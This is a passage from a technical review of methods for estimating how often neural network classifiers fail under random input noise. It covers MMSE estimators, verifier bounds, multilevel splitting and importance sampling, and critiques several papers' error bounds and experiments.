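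The advantage of the MMSE estimator depends heavily on the number of samples. With the 500 samples used in the accuracy tests, the CPU times above imply that it would be only about 1.5 times as fast as Monte Carlo. A GPU can draw roughly 400 Monte Carlo samples in batches in the two seconds that the MMSE estimator needs for 5 samples. Those 400 samples give a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points and a valid confidence bound.

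### The sigmoid shortcut and softmax confidence

To avoid the multivariate normal function, Han and colleagues propose an approximation that is quick to compute and easy to differentiate:

1 − p ≈ 1/(1 + Σ exp(−t_i)).

The estimate 1/(1 + Σ exp(−t_i)) comes from replacing each Φ(t_i) with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−t_i)), multiplying the sigmoids as if the crossings were independent, and dropping the products of exponentials. In the three-class example, it gives 1/(1 + 2e^−2), or 0.787, although the correct value is between 0.954 and 0.977 for any angle between the boundaries. Multiplying t_i by about 1.7 first makes the sigmoid match Φ much more closely, but the estimate is still too low, at 0.938.

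Han and colleagues nevertheless report that the approximation agrees well with the exact function on their networks. This could happen if most images are either far from every boundary, where both functions are near 1, or very close to one, where both are well below 1. The approximation is unusable for rare failures, because at five standard deviations the printed formula gives a failure probability of 0.7% instead of 3 in 10 million.

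The formula looks almost the same as softmax, the function that turns a classifier's logits into confidences. The softmax confidence in class c is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−g_i(x))), which uses the raw leads g_i(x) instead of the standardized distances t_i. The two agree for a linear model if all the u_i have the same length and the leads are divided by σ times that length. Otherwise, softmax confidence doesn't account for how quickly the lead can change. A lead of 1.5 gives the same confidence whether the gradient has length 1 or 30, but the boundary is 1.5 away in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

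As expected, softmax was the least accurate substitute in the tests. Its correlation with robustness was weak for ordinarily trained networks and only moderate for the more robust ones. It can still appear accurate when the noise is small, because confidence and robustness are then both close to 1 for most images.

Han and colleagues also checked whether the MMSE scores reflect visible features of the images. For each CIFAR-10 class, they took the 25 images with the highest scores and the 25 with the lowest, and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. The network classified 92% of held-out images correctly. When they selected the images by softmax confidence instead, it classified 58% correctly, against 50% for guessing. Images with low MMSE scores tended to have neutral colours and objects that blended into the background. The held-out set contained only 50 images, but on CIFAR-100,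 with 500, the figures were 74% and 55%.

### The error bounds and the missing confidence bound

Han and colleagues also state upper limits on the estimators' errors. These apply when each lead is a quadratic function of the input, in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. For the Taylor estimator, the limit is

k · ∏ over i ≠ c of (σλ_i/‖u_i‖),

where λ_i is the strongest curvature of lead i in any direction, k is a constant, and σ now stands for the length of the entire noise vector. For the MMSE estimator, λ_i is replaced by the difference between the strongest and the average curvature.

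The product form can't be right. If one boundary is flat, its λ_i is zero, so the product is zero, which would imply that the Taylor estimate is exact. But the estimate can still be badly wrong if the flat boundary is too far away for noise to reach and a curved boundary determines p.

The mistake is in the appendix proof, which computes the probability that the tangent and the true network differ on every boundary at once. They can give different results for a noisy input if they differ on just one boundary, so the proof should have a sum where it has a product.

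A second mistake affects even the case of two classes. The proof treats u_i·δ as having standard deviation σ‖u_i‖, but if the entire noise vector has length σ, the correct value is σ‖u_i‖/√d in d dimensions. The limit on the error is therefore too small by a factor of √d, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose the lead is 0.1, the gradient has length 1, the noise has length 5.5, and the curvature adds 0.01‖δ‖² to the lead. The printed formula limits the error to 0.022, but the Taylor estimate of robustness is 0.84 and the true value is above 0.9999, an error of 0.16. Correcting the factor raises the limit to 1.2, which is useless because an error in a probability can't exceed 1.

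Without a valid limit on their error, these estimators can't support a claim that p is below a threshold. Monte Carlo bounds hold for any network, but the error of a linear approximation depends on the shape of the network's function everywhere the noise can reach, which neither estimator measures. Larger noise makes this worse, because doubling σ doubles the effect of the gradient but quadruples the effect of the curvature. Han and colleagues recommend average-case robustness for understanding and debugging models. An occasional large error may be acceptable when the goal is to find images that deserve a closer look.

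### Bounding the probability with a verifier's linear bounds

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, obtain a guaranteed limit by using the linear bounds of a verifier such as CROWN in place of an approximation. For one rival class, the verifier supplies two linear functions that enclose the lead g throughout the allowed region:

g_L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ g_U(x).

Whenever g_L is positive, g is positive too. If all the noise stays inside the region, it follows that

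P(g_L(X) > 0) ≤ P(g(X) > 0) ≤ P(g_U(X) > 0).

The outer two probabilities involve only linear functions, so one can compute or bound them without running the network on noisy inputs.

Suppose the noise changes each input value independently and symmetrically by at most ε. Let a be the list of weights in g_L and m the value of g_L at the unperturbed input. A worst-case proof needs m to exceed ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For the probabilistic version, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality:

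P(g_L(X) ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−m²/(2ε²‖a‖²)).

To keep this below 0.01%, m only has to be about 4.3ε‖a‖. If the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit all have equal weight, m has to be 28ε‖a‖ for the worst-case proof. For the same linear function, the probabilistic version would therefore allow an ε about 6.5 times as large.

The actual gains were much smaller. The table gives the average certified ε over 10 images, for fully connected networks with ReLU units.

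| Network | Worst case | Prediction holds for 99.99% of noise | Prediction holds for 5% of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| Digits, 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0240 | 0.0352 | 0.0360 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 units | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |

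The gain at 99.99% falls from 76% for the network at the top to 11% for the one at the bottom. Lowering the requirement from 99.99% to 5% hardly increases ε, which indicates that the linear bounds are what limit it. These bounds have to hold over the whole region, so they loosen as ε grows. Soon g_L is negative even at the unperturbed input, and the method can't certify any probability.

For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the certified ε is about half of one brightness level, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If 30,000 random samples produced no failures, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below 0.01%. Sampling can do this for a network of any size and for much larger noise. The PROVEN limit has no sampling error, and it adds almost no computation once the linear bounds are available. It covers only one rival class, but adding the limits for all nine rivals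 gives a total failure probability of at most 0.09%.

The guarantee doesn't hold for Gaussian noise as Weng and colleagues apply it. Gaussian noise can leave the allowed region, where the linear bounds may not hold. They therefore keep σ at or below ε/3 so that 99.7% of the noise falls inside, but that percentage is correct only for a single pixel. With independent noise on 784 pixels and σ = ε/3, the chance that every pixel stays inside is 0.9973^784, or about 12%. To reduce the chance of leaving the region to 0.01%, ε would have to be about 5.3σ, and one would have to add that 0.01% to the limit on p.

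### Following the distribution through a random network

The methods above treat the whole network as linear or enclose it between linear functions. Another approach tracks the distribution of the units' values from layer to layer, much as interval propagation tracks their ranges. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), develops this approach for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The networks are untrained, with random weights, and their inputs are standard Gaussian.

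The method describes each layer by its cumulants, a series of numbers that characterize a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. Multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants by an exact rule. For the ReLU step, Wu and colleagues expand the function into a series of polynomials and keep the first few terms. For example, if a unit's weighted sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, its average output is √(2/(2π)), or about 0.56. The next layer's means are computed from these averages and the weights.

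The approximation improves with width. In a layer of n units, the covariance between two different units is typically of order 1/√n, so the neglected terms are small. A unit's own variance doesn't shrink with width, so the method corrects for it separately and more precisely. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks became wider. With both corrections, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n^K.

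They prove that, for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, the method needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, they became less efficient than sampling once K reached 4. These ratios count arithmetic operations. In the current code, steps that contribute few of those operations take most of the running time.

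Wu and colleagues' results for rare events are especially relevant to failure probabilities. They replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the expected output became the probability that a unit's weighted sum exceeds 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, their method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near 2 in a million. Random sampling would need about 6 million samples to be that accurate. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tested for probabilities down to roughly 2 in 100 million.

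None of this yet applies to trained networks. The proof limits the average error over random choices of the weights, so it gives no guarantee for any particular network. Training also creates structure in the weights that the method doesn't account for. In its summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) also distinguish random networks from trained ones, and they use sampling for their trained language models.

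Wu and colleagues used the method's estimates to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random network with 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate because the smaller network's weights were no longer random as training went on.

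## Whether sampling can find very rare failures

Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million, but only for untrained networks. Sampling is still the usual method for trained networks, and the number of plain random draws needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of failure. Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951 for a problem in particle physics, avoids this growth. It uses the score s to find the draws that came closest to failing, then searches near them. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks.

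### Reaching a rare event in steps

An event with a probability of one in a million is hard to observe directly, but it can be the last of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. Adaptive multilevel splitting finds such steps as it runs:

1. Draw N inputs from the input model and compute s for each.
2. Find the level L that a fraction ρ of the scores reach, or use L = 0 if that level is above zero. Keep the inputs that reach L and discard the rest.
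3. Copy survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each input M times. A move proposes a small random change and accepts it only if the new input is still in the allowed region and still scores at least L. If the input model isn't uniform, acceptance also depends on how probable the new input is.
5. Repeat from step 2 until L reaches 0, then multiply the surviving fractions together.

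The moves in step 4 form a Markov chain. With enough moves, the copies spread out over all inputs that score at least L, in proportion to their probability under the input model.

For the linear classifier from the start of the report, s is −0.5 at the original image, and the noise gives it a standard deviation of 0.1. With ρ = 0.1, the first level is about −0.37, which one draw in ten reaches. The next levels are about −0.27, −0.19, −0.13, −0.07 and −0.02. Of the inputs that reach the last level, 29% also reach zero, so the estimate is 0.1^6 × 0.29, or 2.9 × 10^−7.

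If the network has no failures, the levels keep rising but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore set a floor, P_min. The running product can only fall, so once it drops below P_min the algorithm stops and returns zero.

### The error under ideal conditions, and the cost

Suppose the moves work perfectly, so that each level starts with N independent inputs from the right distribution. The surviving fraction at level k is then an ordinary Monte Carlo estimate of a probability P_k, with a relative variance of (1 − P_k)/(P_k·N). For a product of independent estimates, the relative variance is

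∏ [1 + (1 − P_k)/(P_k·N)] − 1 ≈ Σ (1 − P_k)/(P_k·N),

where the approximation holds when N is large. If there are K levels and every P_k equals ρ, this becomes

K(1 − ρ)/(ρN), with K = ln(1/p)/ln(1/ρ).

The adaptive version instead fixes the fractions and lets the levels vary, which gives the same variance to leading order. The relative variance grows with the logarithm of 1/p, whereas for plain sampling it grows with 1/p.

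Webb and colleagues mostly used ρ = 0.1, with N = 10,000 and M = 1,000 in their main experiment. With these settings, each level adds 0.0009 to the relative variance and takes 10 million network evaluations, one per move. The table compares the number of evaluations with the number of plain draws that give the same relative error.

| Failure probability p | Levels | Evaluations with splitting | Ideal relative error | Plain draws for the same error |
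|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 2 | 20 million | 4.2% | 55,000 |
| 10^−4 | 4 | 40 million | 6.0% | 2.8 million |
| 10^−6 | 6 | 60 million | 7.3% | 185 million |
| 10^−9 | 9 | 90 million | 9.0% | 120 billion |
| 10^−12 | 12 | 120 million | 10.4% | 93 trillion |

The moves after the last level only produce more examples of failures, so a tester who wants just the estimate can skip them and save 10 million evaluations. Even then, splitting with these settings takes more evaluations than plain sampling unless p is below roughly 10^−5. Plain sampling needs three or four times as many evaluations as splitting when p is 10^−6, and nearly a million times as many when p is 10^−12.

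### Webb and colleagues' experiments

In the main experiment, on the collision predictor's 500 properties, splitting found the 8 violations that 10 billion plain draws had missed. It returned an estimate of zero for all 328 properties that have no counterexample. A positive estimate also proves that a failure exists, because the algorithm can return one only after finding a failing input. Where plain sampling found enough failures for a comparison, the two methods' estimates agreed closely, and 30 repeated runs of splitting varied little.

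A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for the 10 billion plain draws. Webb and colleagues count this as a speed-up of several orders of magnitude for properties where violations aren't rare. That comparison overstates splitting's advantage, because plain sampling doesn't need 10 billion draws for a common event. By the table above, 55,000 draws are enough at p = 0.01, and this network can process those in about a millisecond.

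Webb and colleagues found that a larger ρ biased the estimates, most of all for the rarest events, although in theory it reduces the variance. At ρ = 0.5, a one-in-a-million event takes 20 levels, compared with 6 at ρ = 0.1, so imperfections in the moves can accumulate over more levels. On this network, the number of moves M made little difference at ρ = 0.1 but a large difference at 0.25 and 0.5.

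For images, the number of moves mattered more. Webb and colleagues estimated p for ten test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 at a range of perturbation sizes, using networks with two layers of 256 units. On the MNIST digits, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. The CIFAR-10 colour photographs, which have about four times as many input values, needed more moves. Plain sampling with 5 billion draws confirmed the estimates at larger perturbation sizes. There was no independent check for rarer failures, and the only evidence for those estimates was that they stabilised as the number of moves increased.

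They also tested a DenseNet with 2 million parameters on CIFAR-100, where memory limited N to 300. Each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with an hour for 5 million plain draws, and the two methods agreed. But at p = 10^−6, the ideal relative error of one splitting run with N = 300 is 42%, and the relative error of plain sampling with 5 million draws is 45%. Errors of this size hardly show on the plots, because their logarithmic scale covers many powers of ten. The agreement is therefore good evidence that splitting finds the right order of magnitude on a network of this size, but weaker evidence that its estimates are more precise than that.

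The last experiment followed a digit classifier through 100 rounds of ordinary training and then 100 rounds of Wong and Kolter's robust training, which makes a network easier to certify. The robust training was for pixel changes of up to 0.1. Webb and colleagues measured p on 50 test images along the way. At a perturbation size of 0.1, the typical image already had almost no failures before the robust training began. The robust training improved robustness at 0.2, but at 0.3 robustness began to decline after about 20 rounds. A certificate at 0.1 alone would not have shown any of this. Wong and Kolter's method also ran out of memory when Webb and colleagues tried to compute certificates at 0.2 and 0.3, or at 0.1 before round 32.

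At a perturbation size of 0.1, Wong and Kolter's certificates give a lower limit on the share of images that are robust. The share for which splitting returns zero is an upper limit, because splitting can't find a failure where there is none. Webb and colleagues write that lowering P_min makes the upper limit arbitrarily tight, but this is true only if splitting's moves keep working however far the search has to go.

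A set of failures can be wide in every direction and still fall below the probability floor of e^−250. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a box that spans 73% of the allowed range in each pixel fills only about e^−250 of the region.

### How splitting can miss failures

The method depends on the moves. After each level, the 10,000 inputs descend from 1,000 survivors. If the moves are too few or too short, the copies stay near their parents, and after several levels most of the population may descend from a handful of the original draws. Suppose s never rises above −0.01 in the region around those draws. The levels then approach −0.01 in ever smaller steps, each of which multiplies the estimate by 0.1, until the run ends at the floor. Slow mixing, as this problem is called, therefore tends to make the estimates too low.

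Webb and colleagues try to limit this by moving every input after each level, including the survivors, and by adjusting the length of the moves so that about 23% are accepted.

More moves don't help much if the failures are isolated. If a pocket of failing inputs has a total probability of one in a million and is surrounded by inputs with very low scores, nothing in s leads towards it. With N = 10,000, there is a 99% chance that no initial draw lands in the pocket. In those runs the population moves towards higher scores elsewhere and the estimate is zero. In the other 1% of runs, one draw lands in the pocket, its copies take over the population at the fourth level, and the estimate is near 10^−4, a hundred times too high. The estimates still average 10^−6 over all runs, so unbiasedness, which Webb and colleagues' method has under ideal conditions, is a weak assurance about any single run.

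Splitting also needs a score that varies among non-failing inputs. If they all get the same score, as with a checker that only reports pass or fail, they cannot be ranked and the first level keeps them all, so splitting has no advantage over plain sampling.

An estimate of zero from splitting therefore does not come with a confidence bound. If ten thousand plain draws produce no failure, p is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. Without further assumptions, a splitting run that returns zero after a hundred million evaluations supports only that same bound, which comes from its initial 10,000 independent draws.

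### A test with a stated error rate

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) presents a test of whether p is below a critical value p_c, rather than an estimate of p. At each step, its algorithm, Last Particle, discards only the lowest-scoring of its N inputs and uses that input's score as the new level. It replaces the discarded input with a copy of a survivor, moved t times.

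Under ideal sampling, the number of steps before the level reaches zero follows a Poisson distribution with mean N·ln(1/p) for any network. The test therefore tends to reach a failure in fewer steps when p is larger. It certifies the network if it runs for m steps without reaching a failure, and Tit and colleagues choose m so that a network with p = p_c passes with probability at most α.

With N = 2, p_c = 10^−10 and α = 0.01, the Poisson mean is 46 and m is 64. At 50 moves per step, the test takes about 3,200 evaluations. Plain sampling would need 46 billion draws with no failures to support the same claim.

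The test needs little computation partly because it is imprecise. By the Poisson formula, a network with p = 10^−15, which is 100,000 times better than required, still fails certification about a quarter of the time. With so few inputs, the method also can't usefully estimate p. When p is 10^−10, the typical estimate at N = 2 would be near 10^−14, and only rare, much larger values would bring the average up to p. Tit and colleagues say their test takes four orders of magnitude less computation than Webb and colleagues' method. They compare the computation per step, but Last Particle with N = 2 needs more steps, and allowing for that reduces the ratio to about 4,000 on their figures.

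More seriously, the error rate α is exact only as the number of moves t goes to infinity. Tit and colleagues prove that the distribution approaches the ideal one exponentially fast, but this doesn't establish whether the 20 to 50 moves they use are enough for a particular network. With N = 2 there is only one survivor to copy, so the search follows a single line of descent.

Tit and colleagues could check their test on the aircraft collision networks, because a complete verifier could settle nearly all of the 225 cases. The test certified every property that the verifier had proved. It also certified 9 of the 112 that the verifier had found to be violated, and its decisions were identical in ten repeated runs. Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a critical value that wasn't low enough, but they had set it at 10^−50. These networks have five inputs, so a set of failures that small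 would span on average about 10^−10 of each input's range, which is finer than single-precision arithmetic can represent. Unless the violations are borderline cases, it seems likelier that the search got stuck in the same way each time, in which case repeating a run doesn't protect against the error.

On four networks that classify digits, with p_c = 10^−35 and pixel changes of up to 0.1, the test certified 85% of images in about a second each. An incomplete verifier certified 22% and took nine times as long. As in Webb and colleagues' comparison, the share of images without any adversarial example lies between the two figures. On full ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet50 and noise of up to 0.02 per pixel value, the test certified 81 of 100 images at p_c = 10^−15, with about 1,500 evaluations and 34 seconds for each.

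### Moves that follow the gradient

Engineers call multilevel splitting "subset simulation". *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) points out that its performance depends largely on the quality of the Markov chain, which gradients can improve. Computing a neural network's gradients takes little compute and uses the same method as training. A random step in a space with thousands of dimensions goes almost entirely in directions that don't affect the score, whereas the gradient points in the direction where the score rises fastest.

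*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses gradients in the sampler. Hard levels don't work well with gradients, so the method instead gives each input a weight of exp(−βV), where V is −s for inputs that haven't failed and 0 for those that have. At β = 0, all inputs count equally. As β grows, the weight concentrates on near-failures and then on failures, and the average weight approaches p. The algorithm raises β in stages and multiplies the ratios of average weights between stages, much as splitting multiplies fractions. Between stages, it moves the inputs by Hamiltonian or Langevin Monte Carlo, two kinds of Markov chain whose proposals follow the gradient.

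Their comparison is also the best evidence on how badly slow mixing can affect ordinary splitting. For a digit image with p near 2.7 × 10^−16, Webb and colleagues' method gave much lower estimates unless it made at least 500 moves per level. The gradient-based version needed no more than 10. On an ImageNet photograph and a ResNet18, where p was about 1.1 × 10^−8, Webb and colleagues' method returned zero even with many inputs and moves. About 270 million plain draws would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

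However, the reference values come from long runs of Tit and colleagues' own algorithm, because the true values are unknown. A third method, which used the smooth weights but moved at random, came close to the reference on the ResNet18, though with a wider spread, so the lack of gradients alone can't explain the zeros.

On a linear model with a known answer, the gradient-based versions were clearly better at p = 10^−12 and only moderately better at 10^−6. Langevin moves, the simpler of the two kinds, did at least as well as Hamiltonian ones. Tit and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased and approaches p as the number of inputs grows. But they don't bound its error for a finite number of inputs, so it lacks even the conditional error rate of their earlier test. It also can't be used on models without gradients, and it would lose most of its advantage on a network that masks its gradients,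 as in Goodfellow's rounding example.

### Importance sampling and its weights

Splitting works towards the failures gradually. Importance sampling draws directly from a proposal under which failures are common, then corrects for having done so. Write π(x) for the density of the input model and q(x) for that of the proposal. With M draws from q, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/M) Σ w(x_m)·I_m, where w(x) = π(x)/q(x)

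and I_m is 1 if draw m fails. Its mean is the integral of w·q over the failing inputs. Since w·q = π, that integral is p, provided that q is positive wherever failures can occur. The variance is

Var(p̂) = (1/M)·[∫ over failures of π(x)²/q(x) dx − p²].

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that the best possible proposal distribution reduces this variance to zero. It is the input model restricted to failures, q(x) = π(x)/p, so every draw fails and has weight p. Writing it down requires knowing p and where all the failures are, but a rough approximation can be very effective.

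Moving the centre of the noise five standard deviations towards the linear classifier's boundary makes half of the draws fail. The integral in the variance formula is then e^25·Φ(−10), about 5.5 × 10^−13, so the relative variance is 5.7 per draw. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 570 draws, compared with 350 million for plain sampling.

A proposal that looks harmless can be far worse than none. Suppose the tester instead makes the noise 10% stronger in each of the 3,072 pixel values, hoping to see more failures. This multiplies the average squared weight by only 1.015 in each dimension, but by 1.015^3,072, or about 10^20, over all of them. Nearly all the draws have negligible weights, and a few that almost never occur have enormous ones. This is why importance sampling scales poorly with dimension, which is the reason Webb and colleagues rejected it. The shift towards the boundary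 avoids this problem because it changes the distribution in only one direction.

The estimated error can stay small even when the proposal misses some of the failures. Suppose the classifier has a second boundary, also five standard deviations away but on the opposite side, so that p doubles. Under the shifted noise, the chance of drawing a point beyond the second boundary is about 10^−23. The tester would see nothing unusual in the 570 draws and would report half the true failure probability, with an estimated error of 10%. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), on testing self-driving cars, warns that the rarity of failures can lead to a dangerous underestimate of their rate that is extremely hard to detect. It adds that the leading method with a correctness guarantee gives only an upper bound on that rate, and only under certain conditions.

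The difficulty is therefore to find the failures before sampling them. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use adversarial attacks to find them. In the linear example, an attack would find the direction and length of the shift at once. Tit and Furon report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that the method depends on the attack's success and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. If the attack finds only one of two failing regions, the estimate will be too low for the reason given above.

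A model trained to predict failures can also guide the sampling. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) uses one for agents trained by reinforcement learning, where the random input is the starting situation. Random testing could require more computation than the agent's entire training before it reliably found a single failure. With the learned predictor, the search needed 198 times fewer samples in one setting and 3,100 times fewer in another. The predictor can guide a search without being accurate everywhere, because each failure the search finds is real. Estimating p requires a more accurate predictor, because situations that it wrongly rates as safe may hardly ever be sampled.

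### Splitting across a whole distribution of inputs

All of these methods estimate p around one input at a time. To find the share of inputs whose p is below some tiny threshold, a tester would have to run splitting on hundreds of inputs. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) runs it on a few and predicts p for the rest.

The ACE method draws 200 perturbations of each input and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the score s. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the failure probability would be Φ(μ/σ). RoMA makes a similar assumption, with the same risk of error in the tails. ACE also runs splitting on a random subset of the inputs and fits a straight line relating the logarithm of the splitting estimate to the logarithm of Φ(μ/σ). It then uses this line to correct Φ(μ/σ) for the other inputs.

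The inputs came from a program that generates handwritten characters in 50 classes, so Li and colleagues could sample as many new characters as they wanted instead of reusing a test set. The table shows the estimated share of characters with p at or below each threshold, with the standard deviation over 30 repetitions.

| Method | Characters | Splitting runs | Time | p ≤ 10^−5 | p ≤ 10^−10 | p ≤ 10^−15 |
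|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 100,000 draws each | 25 | none | 7,357 s | 96.7% ± 4.5 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Splitting on every character | 70 | 70 | 7,262 s | 94.9% ± 2.7 | 87.6% ± 3.5 | 76.4% ± 4.7 |
| ACE | 100 | 20 | 2,173 s | 95.2% ± 2.4 | 86.7% ± 4.4 | 74.0% ± 6.7 |
| ACE | 800 | 60 | 6,878 s | 95.0% ± 0.4 | 86.4% ± 0.9 | 73.5% ± 2.8 |

For about the same computing time, ACE covers 800 characters instead of 70, and its results vary much less. Li and colleagues take the smaller spread as a sign of greater accuracy because they consider all the methods unbiased. This reasoning doesn't hold for ACE, because it relies on a fitted line, or for splitting, because an estimate of p can be right on average and still fall below a threshold too often.

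Li and colleagues' estimates may contain such an error, because they used 200 inputs and 10 moves per level on images the size of MNIST digits. For images of that size, Webb and colleagues needed at least 250 moves and Tit and colleagues up to 500. If the splitting runs underestimate p, the fitted line extends the error to every other character, and the reported shares are too high. Plain sampling provides only a loose check, and only at 10^−5.

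Li and colleagues present the result as "PAC (probably approximately correct) verification", meaning that it is within a chosen error of the truth with a chosen confidence. Hoeffding's inequality does give such a guarantee for the step from a sample of characters to all characters the program can generate. With 800 characters and 95% confidence, the error is at most 4.8 percentage points. But this assumes that the method has put each sampled character on the right side of the threshold, and neither splitting with ten moves nor the fitted line guarantees that.

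## What a low failure rate under random noise says about attacks and other noise

Suppose splitting correctly estimates a photograph's failure probability p at 10^−15. An attacker may still need to change the photograph only slightly to cause a failure, because p measures how much of the noise causes failures, not how close the nearest failure is. This is why Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may not suit settings with an effective adversary.

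In high dimensions, random noise almost never lands where an attacker searches. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on 3,072 pixel values has an average length of 5.54, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. The chance that a noisy copy lies within 0.6 of the original is below 10^−2,000. A network could therefore fail on most inputs within that distance without measurably changing p. To infer anything about attacks from noise, one has to assume something about the shape of the failing region between the original and the noisy copies.

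### From a failure rate to the nearest failure

The simplest assumption is that the boundary is flat. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, take the formula for a linear classifier with two classes and solve it for the distance:

distance to the nearest failure = −σΦ⁻¹(p).

If the decision boundary is flat and 1% of noisy copies fail at σ = 0.1, the nearest failure is 0.23 from the original input, while the typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. Under this assumption, adversarial examples can be this close without the boundary having an unusual shape.

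Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with real networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies fail, then ran an attack to find the nearest failure they could. For most images, the distance to that failure was close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with failures farther away than predicted. The attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, so some failures may be closer than the comparison suggests.

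Individual photographs can also depart from the pattern. The network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. If the boundary with that class were flat, it would be 0.246 away, and an attack targeting that class found a failure at 0.189. An attack allowed to target any class found a failure at only 0.024, where the network classified the image as "indri", a kind of lemur.

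The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for any network, if a share p of the noisy copies fail, with p below one half, then at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of a failure. For a given p, the noisy copies are farthest from failure when the boundary is flat. At σ = 0.1, the median distance to a failure can be 0.5 only if p is at most Φ(−5), or 2.9 × 10^−7. Ford and colleagues conclude that increasing this distance requires almost no errors under large noise. For five networks, they found that the measured distances were already close to the limit set by the failure rate.

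However, the inequality applies to the noisy copies, not the original photograph. A network could fail on every input more than 5.7 from the photograph and on none closer. About 1% of noisy copies would then fail at σ = 0.1, as in the linear example, but an attacker starting from the photograph would have to move 5.7 instead of 0.23.

For a given failure rate p, the inequality gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure, and the actual distance can be much smaller. A high failure rate under noise is therefore evidence of nearby adversarial examples, but a low one isn't evidence that there are none. If a region is known to contain no failures, however, noise confined to that region can't cause one.

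### From the nearest failure to random directions

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the distance to the nearest failure with the distance to a failure in a random direction. Let r be the distance to a flat boundary, u the unit vector pointing straight at it, and v a random unit vector. Moving a distance t along v brings the input closer to the boundary by t(u·v). In d dimensions, u·v is typically about 1/√d in size, so the step has to be about r√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 55 times the distance r that an attacker has to move the input.

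The factor √d is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. With one rival class and 3,072 dimensions, the step is between 0.5 and 16 times r√d for the middle 90% of random directions. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues gives a wider range of 0.31 to 33 times r√d, which holds with at least 90% probability.

They also study an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. Such a subspace contains a direction whose component along u is about √(m/d), so the attacker needs a step of about r√(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the step is about 10r. Noise that is mostly random but slightly adversarial can therefore be almost as dangerous as a full attack.

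Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images for each. When m was 1% of d, the average step was within 10% of the prediction for every network. They also built a perturbation entirely from shifted and resized copies of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It was too faint to see but changed the network's answer to "Pineapple".

The theorem covers curved boundaries only if their curvature is very small. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. For the theorem to hold with at least 90% probability for a CIFAR-10 image, the ball's radius must be at least 67 million times r for a single random direction, and about 1,400 times r for a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions. They could check curvature only in two-dimensional slices, and they acknowledge that this is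 not the quantity in the theorem. The boundary of a ReLU network also has corners, where the largest such ball can have radius zero. The measurements are therefore better evidence for the √(d/m) rule than the theorem is.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) obtains the same √d factor for uniform and Gaussian noise on linear classifiers, provided the weights are random. The weights matter when the size of a perturbation is defined as the largest change to any pixel value. Suppose the boundary is a straight-line distance of 0.05 away. If the score depends on a single pixel value, an attacker has to change that value by 0.05, and uniform noise starts to cause failures at the same radius. If all 3,072 values have equal weight, the attacker needs to change each by only 0.0009, while uniform noise needs a radius of about 0.037 before 1% of copies fail.

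### Noise scores and attacks in PRBench

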